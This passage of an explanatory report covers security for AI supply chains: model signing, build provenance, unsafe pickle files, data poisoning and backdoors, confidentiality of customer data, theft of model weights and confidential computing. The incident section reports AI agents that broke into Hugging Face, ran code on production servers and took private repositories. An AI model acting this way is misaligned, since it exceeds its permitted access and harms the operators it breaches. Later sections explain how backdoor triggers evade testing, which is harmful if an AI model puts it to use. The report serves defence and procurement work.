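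Signing the manifest as a whole prevents an attacker from mixing files from different versions of the model. If the firm signed each file separately, an attacker could put the tokenizer from version 4.1 next to the weights of version 4.2, and every signature would still be valid. The package page of *model-signing 1.1.1* specifies that the manifest is a statement in the format of in-toto, a system for signed records of how people make software. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that an envelope around the statement keeps the manifest and its signature in one file.

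People most easily get the expected identity wrong when checking a signature. Any attacker can obtain a genuine certificate for their own email address and sign a tampered model with it. Verification fails only if the person checking specifies the software firm as the expected signer. The attacker's signature would therefore satisfy a contract that requires "a valid signature" without naming the signer.

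An insider with access to the signing system can still sign a model as the company, but this leaves an entry in Sigstore's public log. The company will find the entry only if someone there watches the log for the company's name. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, by Sigstore's developers, therefore slightly overstates the protection when it says that the log keeps a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

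When a model is signed also matters. Sigstore recommends signing inside the training system, when the software saves the model. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial in which the model hub Kaggle signed models during upload, in the name of the account that uploaded them. Publishers then do not have to change anything they do, but a model that was tampered with between training and upload would still get a valid signature. The hub would also vouch for the identities of its users, so an intruder with full control of it could presumably sign in anyone's name, although the log would record the signature.

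Redistribution raises a similar problem. NVIDIA illustrates its "signed" badge with a catalogue page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that the copy is identical to Meta's release. A consumer that cares about this has to compare the files with Meta's.

Many open-weight models have no signature. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues that publishers on Hugging Face rarely signed provenance information. If a model is unsigned, the software firm can record the hashes of its first download and sign the list itself. This protects the firm against changes made after that download, but not against earlier ones.

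### Build provenance and what training lacks

A signature can only reveal changes made to a model after it was signed. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, describes its purpose as showing that nobody has tampered with the file "en route". If an intruder changes the model before it is signed, the developer signs the changed version.

Build provenance covers this earlier period. It is a record of the source code, tools and machines that produced a piece of software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Linux Foundation, grades how far a consumer can rely on such a record:

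| SLSA build level | What the producer provides | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how it built the software, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as releasing a build from the wrong source |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build service generates and signs | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The same from a hardened service, which keeps builds apart and the signing key away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

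None of these levels shows that the source code is harmless. If a programmer puts malicious code into the source, a level 3 service will still accurately record that it built the software from that source.

Ordinary software allows a stronger check, the reproducible build. An independent party takes the same source code and tools, builds the software again and compares hashes. If the producer's build machine added anything else, the hashes differ. The independent party does not have to trust the producer, the build service or anybody's signature.

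This check does not work for training, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different weights. One cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The processors that train a model split such sums among thousands of small units, which finish in an order that varies from run to run. The differences are tiny but compound over millions of training steps.

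An auditor who repeated the training would therefore get a different hash even if everyone had been honest. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that if an attacker breaks into a legitimate training cluster and plants a backdoor, the resulting model will carry valid signatures and provenance, and nobody can expose it by repeating the run. In their view, SLSA and in-toto only "relocate" the gap, from trusting the model to trusting whoever signed the record.

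The argument is sound, but relocating the problem still has some value. Uploading an imitation model to a public hub takes an afternoon, while breaking into a developer's training cluster and signing system is much harder. A signed training record also gives investigators a place to start.

Cesarano and Monperrus consider it most practical to split the work into steps. Cleaning the data, converting the file format and quantizing the weights usually give the same output from the same input, so an auditor can repeat these steps and compare hashes. Only the training step must then be taken on trust. For the document assistant, an assessor could repeat the conversion of the firm's full-precision weights to the smaller version that runs on the servers and expect an exact match. Two other approaches are to check whether a repeated training run gives a statistically similar model, and to have the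 hardware attest to what it ran. Neither is yet available for the largest training runs.

### The software beneath the model

The model is a small part of what has to be intact. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects covering the whole process from collecting data to serving a model. A language model suggested candidates for each role, and the researchers kept each one for which they found a primary source documenting its use in production. They then used each project's package manager to find all of its dependencies.

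The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages including indirect dependencies. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, of which 51 million are general infrastructure, such as software that runs containers and collects logs. The dependencies add another 309 million lines, nearly four for every line in the deliberately chosen projects.

These figures measure size, which is only loosely related to risk. Few organisations run all 48 projects, but a company with a similar set would probably depend on even more code than the researchers counted. They did not follow the dependencies of C and C++ components beyond the first step, and they left out links that arise only while the software runs, such as those to graphics drivers.

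They name four properties that AI systems lack, and support them by argument and example, without measuring them in the 48 projects:

- Verifiability is the ability to establish independently that a component is what its producer says. Training that nobody can repeat exactly rules this out for weights.
- Versioning is the ability to fix all the parts of a system to versions that work together, and to go back to them. The assistant's search index works only with the model that built it, but no package manager knows this, so the firm could replace the model and keep the old index without getting an error message.
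- Observability is the ability to detect a change in behaviour and attribute it to the component that changed. Ordinary software tends to crash when parts do not fit, whereas an AI system goes on giving plausible answers.
- Traceability is the ability to list everything a component came from and everything made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. No software connected the dataset to those models.

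SLSA and in-toto records can list many inputs, so a merged model's record could name all the models that went into it. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore seem to overstate the limits on traceability when they write that these formats can describe only components with a single parent. The larger obstacle, which their paper also discusses, is that developers have commercial and legal reasons not to list those models.

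### Model files that run code

A model file should be a table of numbers, but some formats can also contain instructions. The best known is pickle, Python's standard way of saving an object to disk, which PyTorch uses for its weights. A pickle file is a series of steps for rebuilding the object, and some of those steps can call functions. An attacker can add a step that runs commands on the computer while the model is loading. In February 2024, researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

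Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes this route. It stores the weights as plain numbers with a short description of their arrangement, so loading the file does not run any code from it. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credits the format with guaranteeing "no remote code execution". The guarantee covers only the weights file. Some models need extra Python code to run, and the widely used Transformers library downloads and runs that code from the model's repository if the programmer sets an option called "trust_remote_code". An attacker can still take over a machine by putting malicious code there, even if the weights are in Safetensors.

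Scanners search model files for suspicious content. Hugging Face shows results from scanners made by the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. By April 2025, Protect AI had run 4 million scans across 1.4 million repositories. The scanners miss some attacks. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites work by others in which disguised pickle content got past current tools, and in which attackers caused code to run by changing a configuration file without touching the model file. Scanners also don't detect a model that has learned to give wrong answers if its files contain nothing suspicious.

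Nguyen and colleagues themselves examined what happens after a scanner gives a warning. They took the 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026 and searched for them in public code:

| Where flagged models appear | Count |
|---|---|
| Flagged models named in at least one GitHub repository | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| GitHub repositories that name a flagged model | 5,040 |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged model | 419 |
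| Public applications on Hugging Face that use one | 1,239 |

One small sentiment classifier, flagged because its pickle file can run code, had over 655,000 downloads. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of those had moved to Safetensors.

Many of the flags probably mark files that could be dangerous, rather than files in which someone planted malicious code. The most frequently named model on the list is a test model from Hugging Face's own staff, and another is a popular image recognition model from its original maker. Naming a model in code also doesn't prove that anyone runs it. Still, the figures are good evidence that warnings on a model's page do not reach the people who reuse it.

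For 1,156 of the Python files, the researchers traced how the program handled the model. None of the recurring patterns they found included a provenance check, and some programmers had explicitly allowed remote code. The method looks for patterns that many projects share, so it would miss checks that only a few projects make, as well as checks that a company runs centrally before its programmers can download a model. Even so, if checking were common, some sign of it should have appeared.

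### Two compromises in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use many different language models through the same interface. Early in 2026, attackers compromised a component in the automated system that builds and publishes the library, and released a version with a backdoor. The backdoor stole cloud credentials and other access keys from the machines that installed it. Cesarano and Monperrus report that the release's signatures were valid, because the legitimate build system had produced it. Checking the signatures would therefore have made users more confident about installing the backdoored version.

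Programmers can instead pin a library to one version and its hash, so that the installer refuses anything else. Those who had done this would have stayed on the earlier release until they chose to upgrade. Waiting some days before adopting new versions also gives others time to discover such an attack.

The other case is an intrusion at Hugging Face, the largest public store of models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in. The agents got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data. One was a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset, the same kind of flaw that makes pickle files dangerous. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

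The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report states that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and it verified that its published packages and container images were clean. However, Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a finding that no unauthorised package shipped does not rule out that the intruders had write access. The breach showed that intruders can get deep inside the machines that models pass through on their way to consumers, and that most consumers then have only the model hub's own investigation to rely on.

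If the software firm downloaded the base model in March and recorded its hashes in the inventory, it could compare them with the hashes of the files on the hub in August. If they match, the July intruders did not leave that model altered, whatever Hugging Face's logs contain. Someone who first downloads the model in August could make the same check if the developer had signed the model before uploading it.

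None of this helps an insurer whose supplier uses a hosted model, because the weights never leave the host. The insurer has no file to hash, and can only test the answers to investigate whether the host runs the model it names.

### Poisoning and backdoors

The checks described so far show whether files have changed, but they do not detect a backdoor that was in the model before its maker signed it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats backdoors as a special case of poisoning, in which an attacker alters data or feedback to shape what a model learns.

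In the document assistant, the trigger might be an odd phrase in a letter. The assistant finds the correct clause for ordinary letters, but when a letter contains the phrase, it reports that the policy covers the damage. The claims handler sees a confident answer with a page reference. An accomplice who knows the phrase can put it in any claim.

Natanzi and Tang stress that "poisoning" is too vague by itself, because attackers can poison different things. For the assistant, these include the web text used to train the base model, the few thousand insurance documents used for fine-tuning, and the policies that the assistant searches when it answers. The developer filters the web text, the firm selects the fine-tuning documents, and the insurer maintains its policies. If the firm trains the next version on claims letters, members of the public, possibly including a fraudster, will have written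 some of the training data.

Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that a maliciously trained model can pass standard validation and still misbehave on inputs that an attacker chooses. Cesarano and Monperrus also cite two results by Carlini and co-authors. In one, poisoning 0.01% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor in a model that matches images with text. In the other, poisoning datasets collected from the web was practical for $60.

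Scale may not protect large models from poisoning. In a study published in October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In a collection of a billion documents, 250 would be 0.000025%, whereas poisoning 0.01% would take 100,000 documents, which is a lot to insert unnoticed.

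The backdoor in that experiment was a simple, harmless one that made the model produce gibberish when triggered. Planting subtler behaviour, such as misreading one kind of insurance clause, may take more documents. The largest commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters, and an attacker has to get the documents past the developer's filters. But a consumer should no longer assume that a model is safe because its training data was enormous.

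### Why testing rarely finds a trigger

The obvious way to look for a backdoor is to test the model on many inputs. Suppose that the trigger occurs in one ordinary input per million. The chance that a single random test misses it is 0.999999. The chance that 100,000 independent tests all miss it is 0.999999 multiplied by itself 100,000 times, or about 0.905. So the tests meet the trigger with a chance of only about 9.5%:

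1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

The insurer's 400 acceptance cases would have a 0.04% chance, or one in 2,500, of triggering the backdoor. For a 95% chance, the insurer would need about three million tests. Somebody would also have to know the right answer to each test, since a backdoor that gives a plausible wrong answer is easy to overlook.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the trigger can turn up by accident. An attacker will choose one that ordinary inputs never contain. If the trigger is four words drawn at random from a list of 20,000, there are 1.6 × 10^17 possible sequences, so random testing has almost no chance of finding the right one.

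Specialised detectors look for signs of a backdoor inside the model instead of waiting for the trigger. A consumer that considers one should ask for two error rates, the share of backdoored models it misses and the share of clean models it wrongly flags. It also needs some idea of how common backdoors are. With invented figures, suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of clean models. Among 100,000 models it would flag 90 of the 100 with backdoors, along with 1,998 clean ones:

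| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a backdoor | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean models | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only about 4% of the flagged models have a backdoor, so the insurer should treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof. A pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 9,800, but only if the 90% detection rate applies to the attacks the insurer faces. It may not, because researchers usually measure detection on backdoors they planted themselves, and a capable attacker can test a new backdoor against published detectors before using it.

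Because detection is so uncertain, it makes more sense to reduce opportunities for poisoning and limit the damage. Natanzi and Tang list provenance tracking, signed datasets and private test sets among the defences against poisoned data. The software firm can also run a second model, from a different developer, on the same claims and have a person review cases where the two disagree. A phrase that triggers one model is unlikely to trigger the other. The comparison costs money and produces false alarms, and it fails if both models were built from the same base model or trained on the same poisoned documents.

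### An integrity requirement for the assistant

A valid signature proves that the files are those that a particular party signed, provided that nobody had taken over its keys or its signing system. It leaves open who trained the model, on what data, whether the files are safe to load, and what the model learned. The insurer therefore needs a separate line for each of these points. Because the assistant is an online service and the insurer never receives the weights, the firm carries out most of the checks, and an assessor whom both sides accept inspects the results:

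| What the insurer wants to establish | Evidence from the firm | Threshold | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model is the developer's release | Hashes of the firm's copy and those the developer published | Every file matches | The firm repeats the fine-tuning from a genuine copy |
| The servers run the model that the firm released | Log of signature checks against the firm's named identity | A check each time a server loads the model | The server does not start |
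| Loading the model cannot run hidden code | File formats and loader settings | Weights in Safetensors, remote code off | The firm converts the files before release |
| The firm fine-tuned the model as it stated | Signed training record, with a hash for each dataset | Complete for the firm's own training | The insurer stays on the previous version |
| Nobody planted behaviour in the model | Comparison with a second model on a monthly sample of claims | A person reviews every disagreement | The firm investigates, and withdraws the version if it cannot explain the pattern |

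The insurer can enforce the first three lines strictly, because anyone with the files, settings and logs will reach the same result. The training record depends on the firm's honesty and the security of its machines. The last line requires the firm to look for planted behaviour, since no supplier could honestly guarantee that there is none. If one wrong answer could cost the insurer more than it can afford, the contract cannot make up for the lack of that guarantee, and a claims handler should read the clause before the insurer pays.

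## Protecting data and model weights across organisations: confidentiality

A document assistant can pass every integrity check while unauthorised people read the insurer's uploads. Confidentiality is harder to protect along a supply chain than inside one company, because the parties have to share secrets to do business. The insurer has to send its claims letters to the software firm, which has to run its model weights on a cloud provider's machines.

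### Whose secrets are at stake

| Handover | Secrets that leave their owner | What the recipient, or an intruder there, could do |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer to software firm | Claims letters, staff questions, documents for fine-tuning | Read them, keep them, train other customers' models on them |
| Software firm to cloud provider | Fine-tuned weights, system prompt, the insurer's letters during processing | Copy the weights, read the letters |
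| Software firm to the supplier of a hosted model, if it uses one | System prompt, parts of the letters | Store them or train on them |
| Software firm to insurer | Answers, which reflect the weights and the system prompt | Train an imitation of the assistant |
| Model developer to cloud provider | Unreleased weights, training data | Copy them |
| Dataset compilers to model developer | Text about private individuals | Train a model that later repeats it |

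The system prompt is an instruction that the firm's software adds before every question, for example to tell the assistant which kinds of claim it must not discuss.

The supplier and consumer need protection from each other as well as from outsiders. The firm could train on the insurer's letters, and someone at the insurer could use the assistant's answers to build a competing product. Many of the secrets belong to people outside both companies. A letter about water damage may mention the claimant's illness, a neighbour's phone number and a plumber's bank account. These people have no contract with anyone in the table, so they depend on what the insurer demands on their behalf.

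The table leaves out the open-weight base model's weights because they are already public, but it includes the weights of the firm's fine-tuned version because they cost money to produce and may contain traces of the documents the model was fine-tuned on.

Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, warns against focusing on one kind of data at a time, as policymakers did with training data some years ago and now do with weights. He finds that access controls, monitoring and encryption, which security teams already use for other data, would address many of the risks. He also distinguishes between data at rest on a disk, in motion between machines, and in processing. Encryption works well for the first two, but ordinary software has to decrypt data to process it, and anyone who controls the machine at that moment can read it.

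### What happens to the consumer's data

One uploaded letter becomes several pieces of information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes seven states: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. The firm's server collects the letter and transforms it into entries in a search index. The assistant retrieves a few passages, infers that the claimant was in hospital when the pipe burst, generates an answer and may keep the conversation in memory for the next question. The claims handler then acts on the answer. The terms are the book's own, but they make a good checklist for a contract. If the firm promises only to delete "uploaded documents" after 30 days, the index entries, the answer and the inference about the hospital could all remain.

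Retention is how long a supplier keeps these copies. Under a zero-retention policy, the supplier keeps nothing after returning the answer, but the contract needs to define what "nothing" covers, since logs are usually an exception. Engineers record requests to find faults and security teams record them to find misuse, so a letter may remain in a log long after the firm has deleted the file.

A supplier's promise not to train on letters is separate from its promise to delete them. It can train on a letter and still delete it after a week, or keep letters for years without training on any of them.

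A sub-processor is another company to which the supplier passes the data, such as a cloud host, the maker of a hosted model or a web search service. Each has its own logs and retention period. If the supplier deletes data within 30 days but its search service keeps queries for a year, any data about the insurer's customers in those queries remains exposed for a year.

Buyers seem to rely mainly on written agreements and policies to protect confidentiality. In *S3C2 Summit 2025-09*, Rahman, Acar and colleagues (2026) report a discussion among ten practitioners from eight organisations, who said they mostly addressed concerns about language models and user data through zero-retention policies, isolated environments and legal review. The group was small and came from companies active in software security, so ordinary buyers may well do less.

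Retention terms can also change with the model. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a major project to improve its data retention practices for certain future models "from a safety point of view". The notice did not give new retention periods, but a supplier that looks for misuse has a reason to keep more data. A consumer should therefore ensure that its retention terms cover every model the supplier may substitute, not only the one it signed up for.

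### Memorisation

Training on data matters more than storing it because training is so hard to undo. If a sentence is unusual or repeated in the training data, the model can learn to assign high probability to each word in turn, and will then reproduce the sentence when somebody supplies the opening. This is called memorisation, and fine-tuning on a few thousand insurance documents, with several passes over each, can easily cause it.

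If the software firm sells the same fine-tuned model to other insurers, a claims handler at a competitor could type "The claimant at 14 Mill Lane was in hospital for" and get the true ending. Deleting the original letter from the firm's disks would not help, since the information is now spread across the model's weights. The dependable remedy is to retrain, without the letter, from a version of the model that was not trained on it.

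*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of attack on the confidentiality of training data. In an inference attack, an attacker works out facts about the data, such as whether it included a particular person's record. Revealing that a person's record was included can be damaging in itself if the dataset contains only claims for psychiatric treatment. In an extraction attack, an attacker gets the model to reproduce the data itself.

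Random sampling is a weak test for these attacks, as it is for backdoors. A firm that samples 10,000 ordinary answers and finds no personal data still knows little about what a patient attacker could extract. Removing names before training reduces the harm, but an address and an injury together may identify a person as well as a name does.

### Which promises the consumer can test

The insurer can test some of the firm's promises without entering its premises. The most useful method is to add a few invented letters to its uploads, each with a made-up claimant and a random eight-digit claim number. Some months later, after a new version of the assistant is released, the insurer asks it for one claimant's number through an account that has no access to the insurer's documents. A single guess has a one in 100 million chance of being right, and even 1,000 guesses have only about a one in 100,000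 chance of including the right number. A correct answer is therefore strong evidence that the firm trained on the letters or lets one customer's stored data reach another. Failure to produce the number is only weak evidence that the firm did neither, because models do not memorise everything they train on.

| Promise | Test from outside | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The firm does not train on customer data | Ask for planted numbers after each release | That a model without the numbers never saw the letters |
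| The firm deletes data after 30 days | Ask support staff to investigate an answer from six weeks ago, and see whether they can read it | Backups and copies that support staff cannot see |
| Only listed sub-processors receive data | Put a unique web address in an invented letter and watch who opens it | Companies that store the letter without opening the link |
| Staff do not read conversations | None | The firm's access rules and logs |
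| Customers cannot see each other's data | Search for planted facts from a second account | Faults that appear only under rare conditions |

These tests can reveal that the firm broke a promise, but passing them doesn't prove compliance. The insurer needs either an inspection of the firm, which depends on the audit rights in their contract, or hardware that prevents the firm from reading the letters at all.

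### Theft of weights and the RAND levels

The supplier's most valuable secret is usually the weights, because a thief who gets them avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The US research organisation RAND (2024) made this argument in *Securing AI Model Weights*, citing reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The thief can also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. This matters for consumers too, because someone with a private copy of the firm's fine-tuned weights can try to extract memorised claims letters from it for as long as they like.

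The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and found 38 distinct ways to attack, by the count of Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page from a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then defined five security levels by the attackers that a system can likely stop:

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures |
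|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | Access control, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, encrypted storage and transfer, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through a restricted program, a limit on queries per login, two independent layers of security |
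| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, processing in protected hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, constant response times, eight layers |

The levels are cumulative, but a single neglected copy of the weights makes them ineffective. If a developer protects its main store at SL4 but a researcher keeps a copy on a laptop, a thief will target the laptop.

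The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. In a hypothetical example, a model occupies one terabyte and serves 20,000 people at once. If each person receives 25 tokens a second, at four bytes a token, the answers take up 2 megabytes a second. A hardware device could cap outgoing data at that rate without affecting normal service. An intruder who took over the whole link would need almost six days to extract the weights, and all the customers would notice. If the intruder used only 1% of the link to stay hidden, the theft would take 579 days. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to about 145 days, which is still a long time to remain undetected.

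Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and little burden to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and harmful. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed widely on the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The levels are therefore a rough common vocabulary, and RAND did not present them as a complete standard or a compliance scheme.

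*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since addressed the top level. It specifies a network with no outside connections that contains "weight enclaves", isolated areas with only the software they need. A physical limit on bandwidth at the boundary is meant to keep the weights in even if every other measure fails.

Know-how is harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the methods developers use to improve their models and identifies 44 ways to steal those methods. Bandwidth limits can't stop an engineer from sharing what they remember, and a brief conversation may be enough to reveal some of these methods.

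### Where developers place themselves

Anthropic describes its security by listing the attackers it considers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list for the company's ASL-3 Security Standard: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The list is close to RAND's SL3 and leaves out states that design a new attack for a particular target. The evaluation criticises the company for setting no quantitative threshold for its security.

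Anthropic's October 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap repeats the company's goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The roadmap also shows how difficult isolation is for a company that has to serve customers. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices, though without matching physical controls, and planned to run some inference systems (the machines that answer users) in isolated environments soon. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's policy names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations to the industry, a level above the one its own list of attackers suggests.

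Google uses RAND's scale more directly. Earlier versions of its framework recommended SL2 for models that could help people misuse dangerous capabilities. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the September 2025 version set Security Level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers.

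Google recommends these levels for future models, so they are poor evidence of how well it protects its current ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to accept a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. If every developer justified its security by matching the others, they could all stay at the same low level.

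Both companies assess themselves, and outsiders have little way to check the results. A software firm that entrusts its fine-tuned weights to a large supplier should therefore ask for more specific information than a security level, such as the names of those who can read the weights and the result of the last test in which hired testers tried to steal them.

### Imitation through queries

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many prompts and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes a confidentiality problem when someone distils another company's model against the terms of service.

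Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. By the company's own account, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
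| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic attributes the campaigns "with high confidence" on the basis of network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It says that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their traffic with ordinary customers' requests. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

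Anthropic did not publish the underlying records with this account, and it has a stake in the accusation because it competes with all three developers and argues in the same post for US export controls on chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributed the accusation to Anthropic. The company's traffic figures are plausible, since a supplier can count its own requests. Its further claim that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends in significant part on such extraction needs different evidence, because the number of exchanges does not measure how much a model improved by training on them. DeepSeek also accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

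If the totals are right, they show why limiting each account's usage is a weak defence. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a busy office worker might reach in a month. Anthropic says it instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt.

A narrow product is even easier to imitate. A competitor with a single login could ask 100 questions a day and collect 4,000 answers in 40 days, one for every document in the software firm's fine-tuning data. The firm can forbid this in its contract and watch for users who work through clause types systematically, but it probably cannot prevent it.

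When a supplier monitors how its model is used, honest customers lose some privacy. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, so a supplier can evidently learn a lot about who is sending requests. An insurer that wants zero data retention should expect the supplier to ask for an exception. The insurer can offer one that lets the supplier keep times, volumes and account names, but not the text of the letters.

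### How protected hardware lets a consumer check the code

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps data confidential during processing, when ordinary encryption does not. The hardware encrypts the area's memory so that the operating system, the cloud provider's staff and other programs on the machine cannot read it. The industry calls this confidential computing. RAND placed it at SL4, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production.

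Encryption alone would not satisfy the insurer, which also needs to know what program is running inside the protected area. It can find out by remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded. For the document assistant, this would work as follows:

1. The software firm publishes the program that will handle the letters, along with its expected measurement, which is a hash of the program and its settings. An assessor reads the source code, builds the program independently and confirms that it gives the same measurement.
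2. When a server starts the program, the processor computes the measurement of what it actually loads and stores it where software cannot change it. The program creates a pair of keys inside the protected area and keeps the private one there.
3. The insurer's software sends the server a fresh random number. The processor returns a signed report that contains the measurement, the random number, the program's public key and the version of the processor's own firmware. It signs with a key that traces back to a certificate from the chip's maker.
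4. The insurer's software checks the signature against the maker's certificate. The random number shows that the report is new, and the firmware version shows whether the chip has known flaws. It then compares the measurement with the one the assessor confirmed.
5. If everything matches, the insurer's software encrypts the key to the claims letters with the program's public key and sends it. Only the program inside the protected area can decrypt it. If anything differs, the insurer keeps the key and the server has only unreadable files.

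Language models run mostly on accelerators, so the protected area has to include the accelerators. Each accelerator produces its own signed report, and the program on the main processor checks that report before opening an encrypted channel to the accelerator.

Attestation identifies the program but cannot establish that it is harmless. If the published code copies every letter to a log outside the protected area, the attestation report will still be genuine. The assessor must therefore read the code in step 1, which is feasible because the program, unlike the weights, is ordinary software that people can read and rebuild.

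The same steps protect the supplier. If the insurer wants to run the assistant on its own premises, the supplier can send the weights in encrypted form and release the key only to a machine that attests that it is running a program with no export function. Each party then keeps its secret from the other. If the program measures the weights as it loads them, the insurer also learns which model answered. It could not establish this for a hosted model by hashing files.

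Much of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the accelerator, since the accelerator computes at nearly full speed once the data arrives. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues tested NVIDIA's H100, now an older chip, and found slowdowns of less than 10% for most language model queries and almost none for large models with long texts. A firm with newer hardware should measure its own workload, because an application that sends many short requests to a small model may slow down more.

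Physical access is the main weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers published two attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, on protected areas in Intel and AMD processors. In both, an attacker places a small, inexpensive device between the processor and its memory to interfere with the encrypted traffic or record it. TEE.fail recovered signing keys this way. With such a key, an attacker can forge the report in step 3 for a machine that has no protection, and the forged report will pass all the insurer's checks. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

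The makers' position is consistent, but it leaves the consumer exposed to the machine's owner, whom confidential computing is often advertised to exclude. The technology still stops the much larger number of remote intruders and administrators who have no access to the hardware. An insurer that relies on it also needs guarded data centres and a way to confirm that the chip that signed the report is inside one of them.

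Anthropic is trying another way to establish which model produced an answer. It says in its October update that it has built a prototype, running on its live service, that checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began to sign all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. So far the check is internal, and customers would need access to its results to benefit.

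### Three sample requirements

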